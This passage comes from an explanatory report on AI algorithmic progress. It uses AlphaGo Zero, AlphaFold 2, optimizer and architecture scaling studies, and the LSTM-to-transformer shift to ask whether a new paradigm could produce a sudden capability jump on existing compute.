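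DeepMind also trained an identical network to copy human moves. That network played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. This fits Byrnes's view that imitation gives an AI a head start but later limits it. However, AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, reached a rating of 4,858 and beat top professionals 60–0 online. Learning from people first did not keep it at human level, which supports Greenblatt's view that developers could combine imitation with a new paradigm.

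Architecture also contributed, as DeepMind showed by training old and new network designs on the same games. Residual networks, in which signals can skip layers, added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together, the two changes added more than AlphaGo's original lead over Crazy Stone. Residual networks had already been developed for image recognition, so DeepMind could adopt them ready-made.

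AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while the version that beat Lee had used 48. Training it took a great deal of compute, though people sometimes infer otherwise from the four TPUs. It played 4.9 million games in the three-day run, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, one machine would have needed 12 years, so DeepMind must have run around 1,500 games at a time. The longer run was among the largest of its day. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that it took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 10^23 FLOP, a third to a half of what GPT-3 needed three years later.

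AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the program reached superhuman strength in each game within 24 hours. It surpassed Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training, using 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games.

*Truth From Zero* (2017) calculates that AlphaZero's 64–36 win over Stockfish in chess amounted to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. Critics added that Stockfish had to play without its usual opening library and with a fixed one minute per move. Chess programs had been gaining about 40 points a year, so the lead represented two or three years of progress at most. The new method gained much less in chess, where programmers had been refining their programs for decades, than in Go, as Christiano's argument about neglected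 fields predicts.

By May 2019 Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers built from DeepMind's description of AlphaZero, had beaten Stockfish in a leading computer chess championship. In 2020 Stockfish's developers combined the old and new methods by adding a small neural network to their traditional search, and Stockfish took back the lead.

Training a Go program also came to require much less computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, a program by the engineer David Wu that needed about 50 times less computation than comparable self-taught programs. After 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, it was stronger than a copy of AlphaZero that Facebook had trained on thousands. At threefold a year, a 50-fold gain would take three and a half years, but this one came little more than a year after AlphaZero. A large company with a huge cluster was first to train such a program,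 as Greenblatt expects for a new paradigm, but smaller developers could soon do it too.

### How fast programs crossed the human range

Chess programs took about three decades to go from the level of ordinary club players in the late 1960s to beating the world champion in 1997. Go programs made the later part of that climb faster. In 2008 MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat a professional who had given it a nine-stone handicap. According to the British Go Association, he put its strength at 2 or 3 dan. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, equates a top professional with a 9-dan amateur, so programs covered the last six or seven grades in the eight years to 2016.

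AlphaGo Zero covered the same range in about a day of training, but that day excludes the research needed to develop the algorithm, which the eight years include. For assessing an overhang, it is more useful to know how much extra compute it takes to go from a good human level to far above it.

In his comments on Byrnes's post, Greenblatt estimated how quickly AlphaGo Zero's skill rose with training compute. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, its rating went from 2,400, about the level of the world's 1,000th best player, to 4,000, somewhat above the best. If there are between 100,000 and a million serious players, it gained about 1.9 standard deviations of human skill for less than three times the compute, or roughly four standard deviations per tenfold increase.

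Greenblatt thinks this figure is too high. Ratings within one run can rise misleadingly fast, because engineers reduce the learning rate during training and because the best network size depends on the length of the run. The larger network seems to have needed more compute than the smaller one to reach the same two ratings. He settled on two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a program would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to three standard deviations beyond the best human.

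Greenblatt uses these numbers to argue that even AlphaZero needed much more compute to cross the human range. With an overhang, though, a 300-fold increase could be easy. A developer whose AI reached the skilled level with 300 chips could repeat the run on a cluster of 100,000 and get a strongly superhuman AI in the same amount of time. For AI that matches top experts in general work, Greenblatt expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. The same climb would then take nearly 40,000 times more compute, or 12 million chips, far more than any company has. How sudden a jump is therefore depends heavily on whether the new paradigm gains skill from compute as AlphaZero did or as language models do.

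### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, research groups have tested their prediction programs in the CASP contest. The organisers hand out amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. They score each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly according to how many amino acids are close to their true positions, and regard a prediction that scores about 90 as comparable in accuracy to an experimental result.

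For the hardest proteins, the best team's median score stayed at or below about 40 from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to 59 in 2018, when the next best team scored 53. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 across all the proteins tested. Its typical error in backbone position was about a third of the next best team's.

Whether AlphaFold 2's gain counts as a jump depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. The top score rose by 28 points from 2018 to 2020. At the 2016 to 2018 rate of more than nine points a year, that gain came only about one year early. At the average rate since 2006, less than two points a year, it came around 16 years early. The first AlphaFold had already sped up progress by 2018, so anyone who followed the contest had two years' warning.

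DeepMind redesigned the system between the two contests. The first AlphaFold used a network from image recognition to predict the distance between each pair of amino acids, and a separate program then searched for a shape that fitted those distances. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes the new version, which uses one network to produce the shape directly.

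AlphaFold 2 starts with sequences of the protein from many species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably in contact. The network uses attention, the comparison method found in transformers, to pass information back and forth between these sequences and a table of amino-acid pairs. It also checks the pairs in threes, since two sides of a triangle limit the length of the third. It then places the amino acids in space and feeds its answer back in to refine it. Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the design one by one and found that no single part explained the whole improvement.

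Training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores. At 40% utilisation, that is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. The cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier could do this in little more than a minute. Of the three systems, AlphaFold 2 is the clearest case of a large improvement that came mainly from a better design. However, it learned from only about 170,000 known protein structures and already scored close to the maximum, so DeepMind had little reason to train it again with a thousand times more compute.

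Competitors also caught up quickly with AlphaFold 2. By July 2021 a University of Washington team had come close to its accuracy with RoseTTAFold, which it based partly on what DeepMind had said publicly about AlphaFold 2's design. In 2022 an academic group trained its own version, OpenFold, to about the same accuracy as AlphaFold 2.

Yudkowsky accepts that the first AlphaFold foreshadowed the second, but says only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. A technology can go from interesting to useful suddenly even when its scores rise fairly steadily.

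### From narrow tasks to general ability

These cases support Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years between a new paradigm's first impressive results and superhuman ability. AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol in five months. If the first paper's 20 authors all worked on it full-time, the improvement took about eight person-years. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 19 equal lead authors, and two years of their time would be 38 person-years. Like Byrnes's estimate, these rough counts leave out all earlier work.

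It is harder to say whether general ability could develop in the same way. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson, who had doubted that architecture matters much compared with accumulated knowledge and many specialised tools. AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over thousands of years and had a simpler design, yet it became stronger. Hanson replied that one narrow program built around one simple tool is little evidence of how complicated a broadly capable system has to be. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of whose predictions had held up, one commenter called game-playing AI an exception so far.

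Hanson's reply is strong because Go has features that most work lacks. AlphaGo Zero knew the rules perfectly, could simulate any sequence of moves, and knew for certain who had won each game. It also played 4.9 million games in three days, while a person who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000. An AI can't learn to run a company by practicing on millions of simulated ones. An AI built on Byrnes's paradigm would have to learn from far less experience, as people do, and neither AlphaZero nor AlphaFold 2 could do that.

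Programming and mathematics are closer to Go, because a computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof within seconds. If a new method improves as abruptly as AlphaZero did, it will probably do so in these fields first. AI research depends on programming and mathematics more than on any other skills, so a jump limited to them at first might soon spread to other abilities.

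## Why improvements found at small scale often shrink at large scale

Researchers test most new ideas on small models because large training runs cost too much to repeat. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) puts the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens at about $100,000. That run takes roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute in a frontier run in late 2026. The case for a sudden jump therefore depends on whether an advantage found in small experiments holds in large ones. Much of the advantage often disappears, for several reasons.

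### How two scaling curves can cross

Suppose a new method beats the old one in small runs but improves more slowly as compute grows. In the scaling law L(C) = E + A × C^(−α), the new method then has a smaller A and a smaller α. The table shows a made-up case in which α is 0.05 for the old method and 0.04 for the new one.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Removable error, old method | Removable error, new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
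|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 10^22 | 1.26 | 1.17 | 4 |
| 10^24 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.6 |
| 10^25 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 10^27 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.4 |

A researcher with eight H100s could do the 10^20 FLOP run in about nine hours and would find a tenfold gain. At 10^25 FLOP the gain disappears, and at 10^27 the new method needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old one. A second test at 10^22 would have shown the gain shrinking, so researchers who train models of several sizes may be able to predict when the new method will stop being more efficient.

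### Poorly tuned baselines

Some gains were smaller than they looked even at small scale, because inventors tend to spend more time finding good settings for their own method than for the baseline, the method they compare it with.

Optimizers, the rules that decide how to change each parameter after a batch of training data, are a good example. Most developers of language models have used one called AdamW, and inventors of newer optimizers have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Many inventors had tested their optimizers against AdamW with settings copied from the recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, which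 is enough to explain many of the claims.

Wen and colleagues then searched for good settings for every optimizer and found that poor tuning had inflated the original claims. The real gain also shrank as models grew, with the best alternatives running about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A 1.1-fold speedup is still worth having in an expensive run, and the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model with a variant of one of these optimizers.

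A second comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), also found that some optimizers lost their lead over AdamW in larger models, but it ranked the best ones differently. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because that study's most thorough tests used much smaller batches of data.

Gains can disappear even without a change in scale. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one shared codebase. They trained models that used roughly as much computation as a 223-million-parameter transformer, with the same data and settings, then tested them on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most changes did not meaningfully improve results. The ones that helped were mostly minor,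 needed more parameters or time, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

A new design may perform poorly because it needs different settings, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer over and over. This reduced its loss (its prediction error) from 2.40 to 2.27, but the ordinary transformer reached 2.18. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

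### Built-in assumptions

Every architecture is built on assumptions about its data. A convolutional network, a common design for images, assumes that nearby pixels are related and that the same shape can appear anywhere in a picture. These assumptions help when there are few training images. With many images, a more flexible network can learn the same regularities from the data, along with any exceptions.

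*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared vision networks with the primate visual system. Convolutional networks resembled that system fairly well even before training, while flexible networks needed much more data to catch up. Larger datasets eventually reduced the differences. In *Scaling MLPs* (2023), a very simple network with almost no built-in knowledge of images reached 95% accuracy, given enough scale, on a standard test of small photographs.

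Tay, Dehghani and colleagues looked for such effects in language models in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the loss after pre-training for four of the architectures, where lower is better. In the gated transformer, one part of a layer controls how much of another part gets through. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, combines attention with convolutions. The lightweight convolution model uses a window of neighbouring words instead of attention.

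| Size of the standard transformer | Standard transformer | Gated transformer | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| 60 million | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| 223 million | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.95 |
| 738 million | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.75 |

The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead of the standard transformer at the smallest size and behind it at every other size. The gated transformer's lead of 0.12 had disappeared by the largest size. The convolutional model started close to the standard transformer and ended far behind, possibly because its short window excludes distant words that a larger model could learn to use.

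Of the ten architectures, the standard transformer improved most steadily with scale, although it was not the best at every size. However, Tay and colleagues trained every model with a recipe developed for standard transformers, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. The gated design has also done well in practice, and Meta's Llama models and many others use a version of it.

People also build assumptions into training data. Developers usually filter the web text that the nonprofit Common Crawl collects and keep only a small part of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) takes its title from a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with enough compute eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. The paper compares five filters against using no filter, on a sample of 670 million tokens.

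For a model of 15 million parameters, four of the five filters seemed likely to stay ahead of unfiltered text however long training lasted. For models of 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text eventually beat all five. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, and a large model soon has little left to learn from that amount of text. Large models could even learn from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

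Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would start to outperform training on filtered text at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 200 times the likely compute of a frontier training run in late 2026, so filters should still help today's largest models. The estimate is uncertain because the largest sample in the experiments was 1/24,000 the size of the full collection.

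### Gains that overlap

Ten improvements of 10% each would multiply to a 2.6-fold gain, but only if each one works as well when the others are present. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this on transformers with a few million parameters. They started from a modern design and reversed one change at a time. For example, a newer way of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain.

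The separate efficiency gains from the four kinds of change studied together multiply to 3.55, but reversing all four at once showed that the modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one. Including the earlier switch from recurrent networks to transformers raised the expected gain to 21.7-fold and the measured gain to 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues explain this by comparing the transformer to a modern car. With a Model T engine, such a car might run worse than the original Model T, because its other parts would not fit the old engine. Swapping only the engine would then exaggerate how much engines have improved. Parts of a neural network may likewise be suited to each other, so that removing one hurts performance more than introducing it helped.

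The size of the overlap depends on how one measures it. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead, they found a combined gain of 2.7, much closer to 3.55.

A university group may test a new idea in a small experiment on a plain transformer, while a large company has already added dozens of improvements to its own. If one of those improvements solves the same problem, the new idea adds little to the company's frontier run.

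### Training that fails only in larger models

Large networks usually have more layers than small ones. If each layer slightly amplifies the signals that pass through it, the effect can be harmless in a small model but ruin a larger one.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) updated the 2021 study with 19 mostly newer changes. They first trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens. They trained the baseline three times to measure how much scores vary by chance from run to run. Only two changes beat the baseline clearly enough to rule out luck, given how many they had tested.

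One of these, HybridNorm, changes where the network rescales its signals. At 3 billion parameters, with 28 layers instead of 24, training collapsed in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Two other changes also failed only at the larger size. Different settings might have prevented these failures, since Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings throughout. A fuller version of one of the two has worked in a much larger model, according to its inventors.

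The rest of the study is more encouraging. Seven changes that had looked at least slightly helpful at 1.2 billion parameters also trained successfully at 3 billion, and all seven beat the baseline by more than before. However, Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so one unlucky run could have made all seven look better than they are. The ranking also changed a lot, and the best change at the smaller size fell to sixth place.

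### Tests that miss what a model has lost

Researchers often judge a new architecture by its loss, which averages over every token in a text. A model can lose an important ability without much effect on that average. When Zhao and colleagues tried a different formula for attention, called sigmoid attention, the loss rose by only 2.4%, but average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by 16 percentage points.

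Accuracy on standard tests can be misleading too. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, some ordinary transformers and others with linear attention. Linear attention replaces the ordinary transformer's word-by-word comparison, called full attention, with a running summary of fixed size, much like a recurrent network's, which takes less computation on long texts. The best linear models matched or beat the transformers on 13 standard tests, which mostly measure knowledge stored in the parameters.

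Allen-Zhu then gave the models a few statements about people's birth years, mixed with 500 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. Every linear model did worse than the transformers of the same size. A test can also be too hard to reveal differences between designs. When a question required combining two such statements without writing out any reasoning, no model reliably did better than guessing.

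Small experiments can also hide a real gain. Allen-Zhu's "Canon layers", which pass information directly between neighbouring tokens, made no clear difference to 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. With a trillion tokens, they consistently helped. At 8 billion parameters, they saved about 30% of the training tokens, and the saving showed no sign of shrinking with scale. Allen-Zhu had discovered the layers using even smaller models and artificial tasks, each designed to measure one skill.

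### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax ran into several of these problems with a commercial model. In January 2025 it released MiniMax-Text-01, which used linear attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. Its M2 model, released that October, used full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

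In small experiments, the mixed design scored as well as full attention on the popular tests of the time, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and long documents. In larger models, however, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where the model has to connect several pieces of information. The team wrote new tests for this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match full attention again. But Sun did not know whether those tests would still predict performance in a larger model, or what other weaknesses the team had missed.

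Linear attention also had engineering problems. It was more sensitive to rounding errors, which caused serious trouble when MiniMax trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful answers). Many linear designs leave chips idle while data loads from memory, even during training. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once a text is a few thousand tokens long. But developers had to adapt the methods that already made full attention fast, such as storing the work done on earlier parts of a conversation, before they could get that benefit in a product.

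For M2, MiniMax also tested sliding-window attention, in which some layers look only at recent words. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares it with full attention in a model of 230 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active for each token:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
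| Finding several items in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding several items in 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from English with a grammar book in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

On the first three tests, sliding windows seem to save computation without lowering scores, and the losses appear only on long texts. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, though, because MiniMax added the windows to a partly trained model. Sun noted that a network forms many of its long-range attention patterns early and can hardly change them later. A model trained with sliding windows from the start might have done better.

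The weaknesses MiniMax found in its earlier designs delayed its switch to attention that needs less compute, but the company did not abandon the idea. Sun expected such attention to become more useful as texts grew longer. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the company returned to it for its next series, in the form of sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the earlier ones.

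### A radical claim from a tiny model

In June 2025 the startup Sapient Intelligence announced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which seemed to offer the kind of efficiency that Byrnes expects from a new paradigm. It has only 27 million parameters, divided between a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. Sapient trained it on about 1,000 examples per task and reported a score of 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. Some language models thousands of times larger scored lower. The model also solved difficult Sudoku puzzles and mazes.

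ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the puzzle contest, tested the model on hidden puzzles that August. The model scored 32%, still impressive for its size, but only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score changed by only a few points. Most of the benefit came from letting the model revise its answer repeatedly and training it on many altered copies of the puzzles.

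The training data also included the worked examples that accompany each test puzzle, but not the test answers. ARC Prize found that the model did nearly as well when it trained on those puzzles alone, so it was mostly learning the specific puzzles it would be tested on. A language model has to handle tasks that its developers did not prepare it for. Sapient's results are therefore weak evidence of how much compute its design would save in a general AI system, and results at a single model size cannot be used to estimate whether any saving would grow or shrink with scale.

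### Most tests compare variants of one paradigm

Nearly all the language models in these experiments, including the ten architectures that Tay and colleagues compared, learn by predicting text. The high failure rate among changes to the transformer is a reason to doubt the next such change, but much weaker evidence against a paradigm that learns in another way.

These gains were also small. A badly tuned baseline can make a useless optimizer look twice as fast, but it could hardly produce a false 10,000-fold gain. A gain that large could also shrink a lot and still be large. If it shrank as in the made-up case of the crossing curves, by a factor of about 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute, a 10,000-fold gain at 10^21 FLOP would still be about 1,600-fold at 10^25. A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method would then match a run of 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP with the old one, which is probably more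 than the largest training runs of late 2026 use.

Nobody knows whether a new paradigm's advantage would shrink that slowly. Researchers have tried hundreds of changes to the transformer but have scaled up very few entirely different ways of learning, so there is no comparable failure rate for new paradigms.

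## Methods whose advantage grows with scale

Some improvements become more valuable as training runs grow. The best-documented example is the transformer, whose advantage over recurrent networks was modest in small models and seems to have become very large in big ones. If the next architecture's advantage also grew with scale, small experiments would understate what it could do on existing chips.

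The main evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI had estimated that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach's team tested well-known improvements on small models, including the switch to transformers, the combined gain was less than tenfold. Results from other researchers added less than another tenfold, which left a factor of at least 200 unexplained.

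### Comparing LSTMs with transformers

The team trained three types of small language model on web text and measured how quickly each improved with compute. The types were the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which was the standard recurrent network before 2017, a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer without four later refinements. The models had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The largest run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in eight minutes.

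For each architecture, the researchers searched equally hard for the best learning rate at several model sizes, then used the pattern to set the rate at other sizes. They subtracted the error that no amount of compute removes and fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute. The removable error fell as C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut this error by 19% for transformers and 14% for LSTMs.

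The retro transformer had almost the same scaling exponent as the modern one, and so did a modern transformer trained with an older, simpler optimizer. The newer architectural refinements and optimizer therefore reduced the compute needed for training by about the same factor at every size, whereas the switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent.

### How a difference in slope becomes a growing gain

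Suppose the old method's removable error is A × C^(−a) and the new method's is B × C^(−b). If the new method trains with compute C, the old one needs some larger amount, C_old, to reach the same error:

A × C_old^(−a) = B × C^(−b)

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C_old / C = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

The first factor is a constant, so the gain grows as C^(b/a − 1). With a = 0.067 and b = 0.093, b/a − 1 is 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

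The growth rate can also be estimated from the gains at two levels of compute. Using the first version of the paper, Forethought puts the transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 28 at 10^17. The gain rose 4.7-fold while compute rose 100-fold, which gives an exponent of log(4.7) / log(100), or about 0.33. The table extrapolates from this trend.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
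|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 | Experiment |
| 10^17 | 28 | Experiment |
| 10^19 | 130 | Extrapolation |
| 10^21 | 600 | Extrapolation |
| 10^23 | 2,800 | Extrapolation |
| 10^26 | 30,000 | Extrapolation |

The two experiments are only a factor of 100 apart in compute, and the last row uses a billion times more than the larger one, so small changes in the data make a big difference to the result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, lead author on the 22,000-fold estimate, puts the second measurement at 26-fold and 3 × 10^16 FLOP. That raises the exponent to 0.42 and the gain at 10^26 FLOP to about 240,000-fold. Ho was already uneasy about the paper's own extrapolation, which stops at around 10^23 FLOP.

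The LSTMs may also have been unusually weak. The largest had 20.5 million parameters, but 19.3 million of them were in the table that turns 50,257 possible tokens into numbers. Only 1.2 million were used for recurrent processing, in a single layer, while the largest transformer had 16 layers. The researchers tried two layers, but this performed worse. They didn't test later recurrent designs such as xLSTM, and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, since the field took years to learn how to scale transformers well.

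Earlier research on whether architecture changes the slope is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that transformers also improved faster than LSTMs in speech recognition. But Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) saw little change in the exponent across architectures. The direction of the transformer result seems fairly secure, because Ho's 2024 study of real models also attributed a 60-fold gain to the switch to transformers. The estimate of the gain at 10^26 FLOP is close to a guess.

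### Where the missing progress went

A gain that grows with scale would explain most of the puzzle. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, the improvements in the paper multiply to a combined gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and data accounts for a factor of 3.7, and everything else accounts for a factor of 2.6. The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

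The total is uncertain. It was 6,930 instead of 3,360 in the version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. Neither figure includes gains from better training data or better ways of splitting text into tokens, which the researchers put at no more than about 3-fold and 1.7-fold. Including both would raise 3,360 to at most around 17,000.

A second gain that depends on scale came from a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. For a run of 10^23 FLOP, their rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. In 2022, DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens for the same compute. By the formula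 in DeepMind's paper, the new rule is 1.2 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP and about seven times as efficient at 10^23.

When gains depend on scale, measured progress can continue without new discoveries. If compute grows fourfold a year and the exponent is 0.33, the transformer's gain over the LSTM rises by nearly 60% a year, even if everyone keeps training the same transformer and the algorithm is therefore no better than last year's.

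### How a modest result could hide a large gain

Suppose a new architecture improves on the transformer's scaling slope by the same proportion as the transformer improved on the LSTM's. A student tests it with 10^19 FLOP, about seven hours on one H100, and finds that it is six times as efficient as a transformer. If its advantage grows as compute raised to a power between 0.33 and 0.39, it would be roughly 1,300 to 3,100 times as efficient at 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in a month.

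The method might even look like a failure at first. If it needed five times as much compute as a transformer at 10^19 FLOP, it would catch up at around 10^21 and be 40 to 100 times as efficient at 10^26. The student would have good reason to abandon it long before then. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility and conclude that limits on compute can keep researchers from finding better algorithms as well as from using them.

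However, a steep slope is easy to see if researchers test more than one size. The student who found a sixfold gain at 10^19 FLOP would have found a gain of only about 1.3-fold in a run at 10^17 FLOP, which takes four minutes on the same chip. Large companies can also run much bigger tests. If a company first measured the sixfold gain at 10^21 FLOP, only five factors of ten would remain before 10^26, and the gain would reach about 280- to 520-fold. At the rate Greenblatt uses, that is about two years of overall AI progress. A gain of many thousandfold would require a steeper slope or a larger initial advantage.

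### Why researchers might notice such methods gradually

The two historical examples suggest that people tend to find these methods as compute grows. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the 2020 rule survived for two years because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because showing that it was wrong took a series of expensive runs. Once the mistake mattered, researchers found it fairly soon.

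A University of Chicago team reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and some small tests. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of the team reports that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances, and could not simply scale up a small version. This is evidence against Byrnes's scenario of a small group with ten chips, at least if the next paradigm resembles the earlier ones.

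Forethought compares two views of the supply of ideas. In the first, each improvement gives the same gain at any scale, so larger experiments don't make it easier to recognise, and finding it two years later doesn't make it more valuable. In the second, gains grow with scale, so each increase in compute makes another group of methods worth using and easier to notice.

A method whose advantage grows with scale causes a sudden jump only if researchers miss it while compute increases. If they find it when its gain is still small, the gain grows gradually with their training runs. In Forethought's example, a method that gives a threefold improvement today might give a 100-fold improvement if it were discovered later, when more compute was available. A sudden 100-fold gain equals about four years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year.

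Most companies concentrate on one architecture, so they may well overlook a method that needs a very different design. They are less likely to miss a change that any engineer can add to a transformer and test at several sizes.

### Slower progress at a fixed amount of compute

Scale-dependent gains also mean that, at constant compute, algorithms have improved more slowly than people thought. According to Forethought, the first version of the paper implied a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew as it did in large training runs, a doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months.

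Even the slower figure comes mostly from the switch to transformers, which gave a 60-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP according to the line in the table above. Everything discovered afterwards added only a factor of 2.6, a doubling time of nearly six years. On these numbers, a team with a small, fixed budget that already used transformers gained very little from later algorithmic changes. A large new gain at fixed compute would break with this history.

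This calculation is weakest on mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach and colleagues did not test them, but took a twofold gain from the literature and assumed it was the same at every scale. Forethought cites two papers that found larger gains, which grow with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

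The two papers disagree sharply, because the larger gain comes at the smaller scale. But there is good reason to think twofold is too low. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the research group's summary of the paper, pointed out that the two kinds of model need different amounts of text for the same compute. A study that does not find the best amount for each will understate the gain.

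If the higher estimates are right, researchers made a third large scale-dependent improvement while still using the transformer architecture. In that case, companies with big clusters benefited from later algorithmic progress much more than the 2.6-fold figure suggests.

### Competing estimates of the yearly rate

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ partly because they count different things. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, included more efficient use of hardware in his 2025 figure. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, reports an experiment with public model designs and text collections. Ho's 2026 best guess covers all of training, including the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training.

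| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 1.3-fold | The learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.6-fold | Public designs and text, 2019–2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP |
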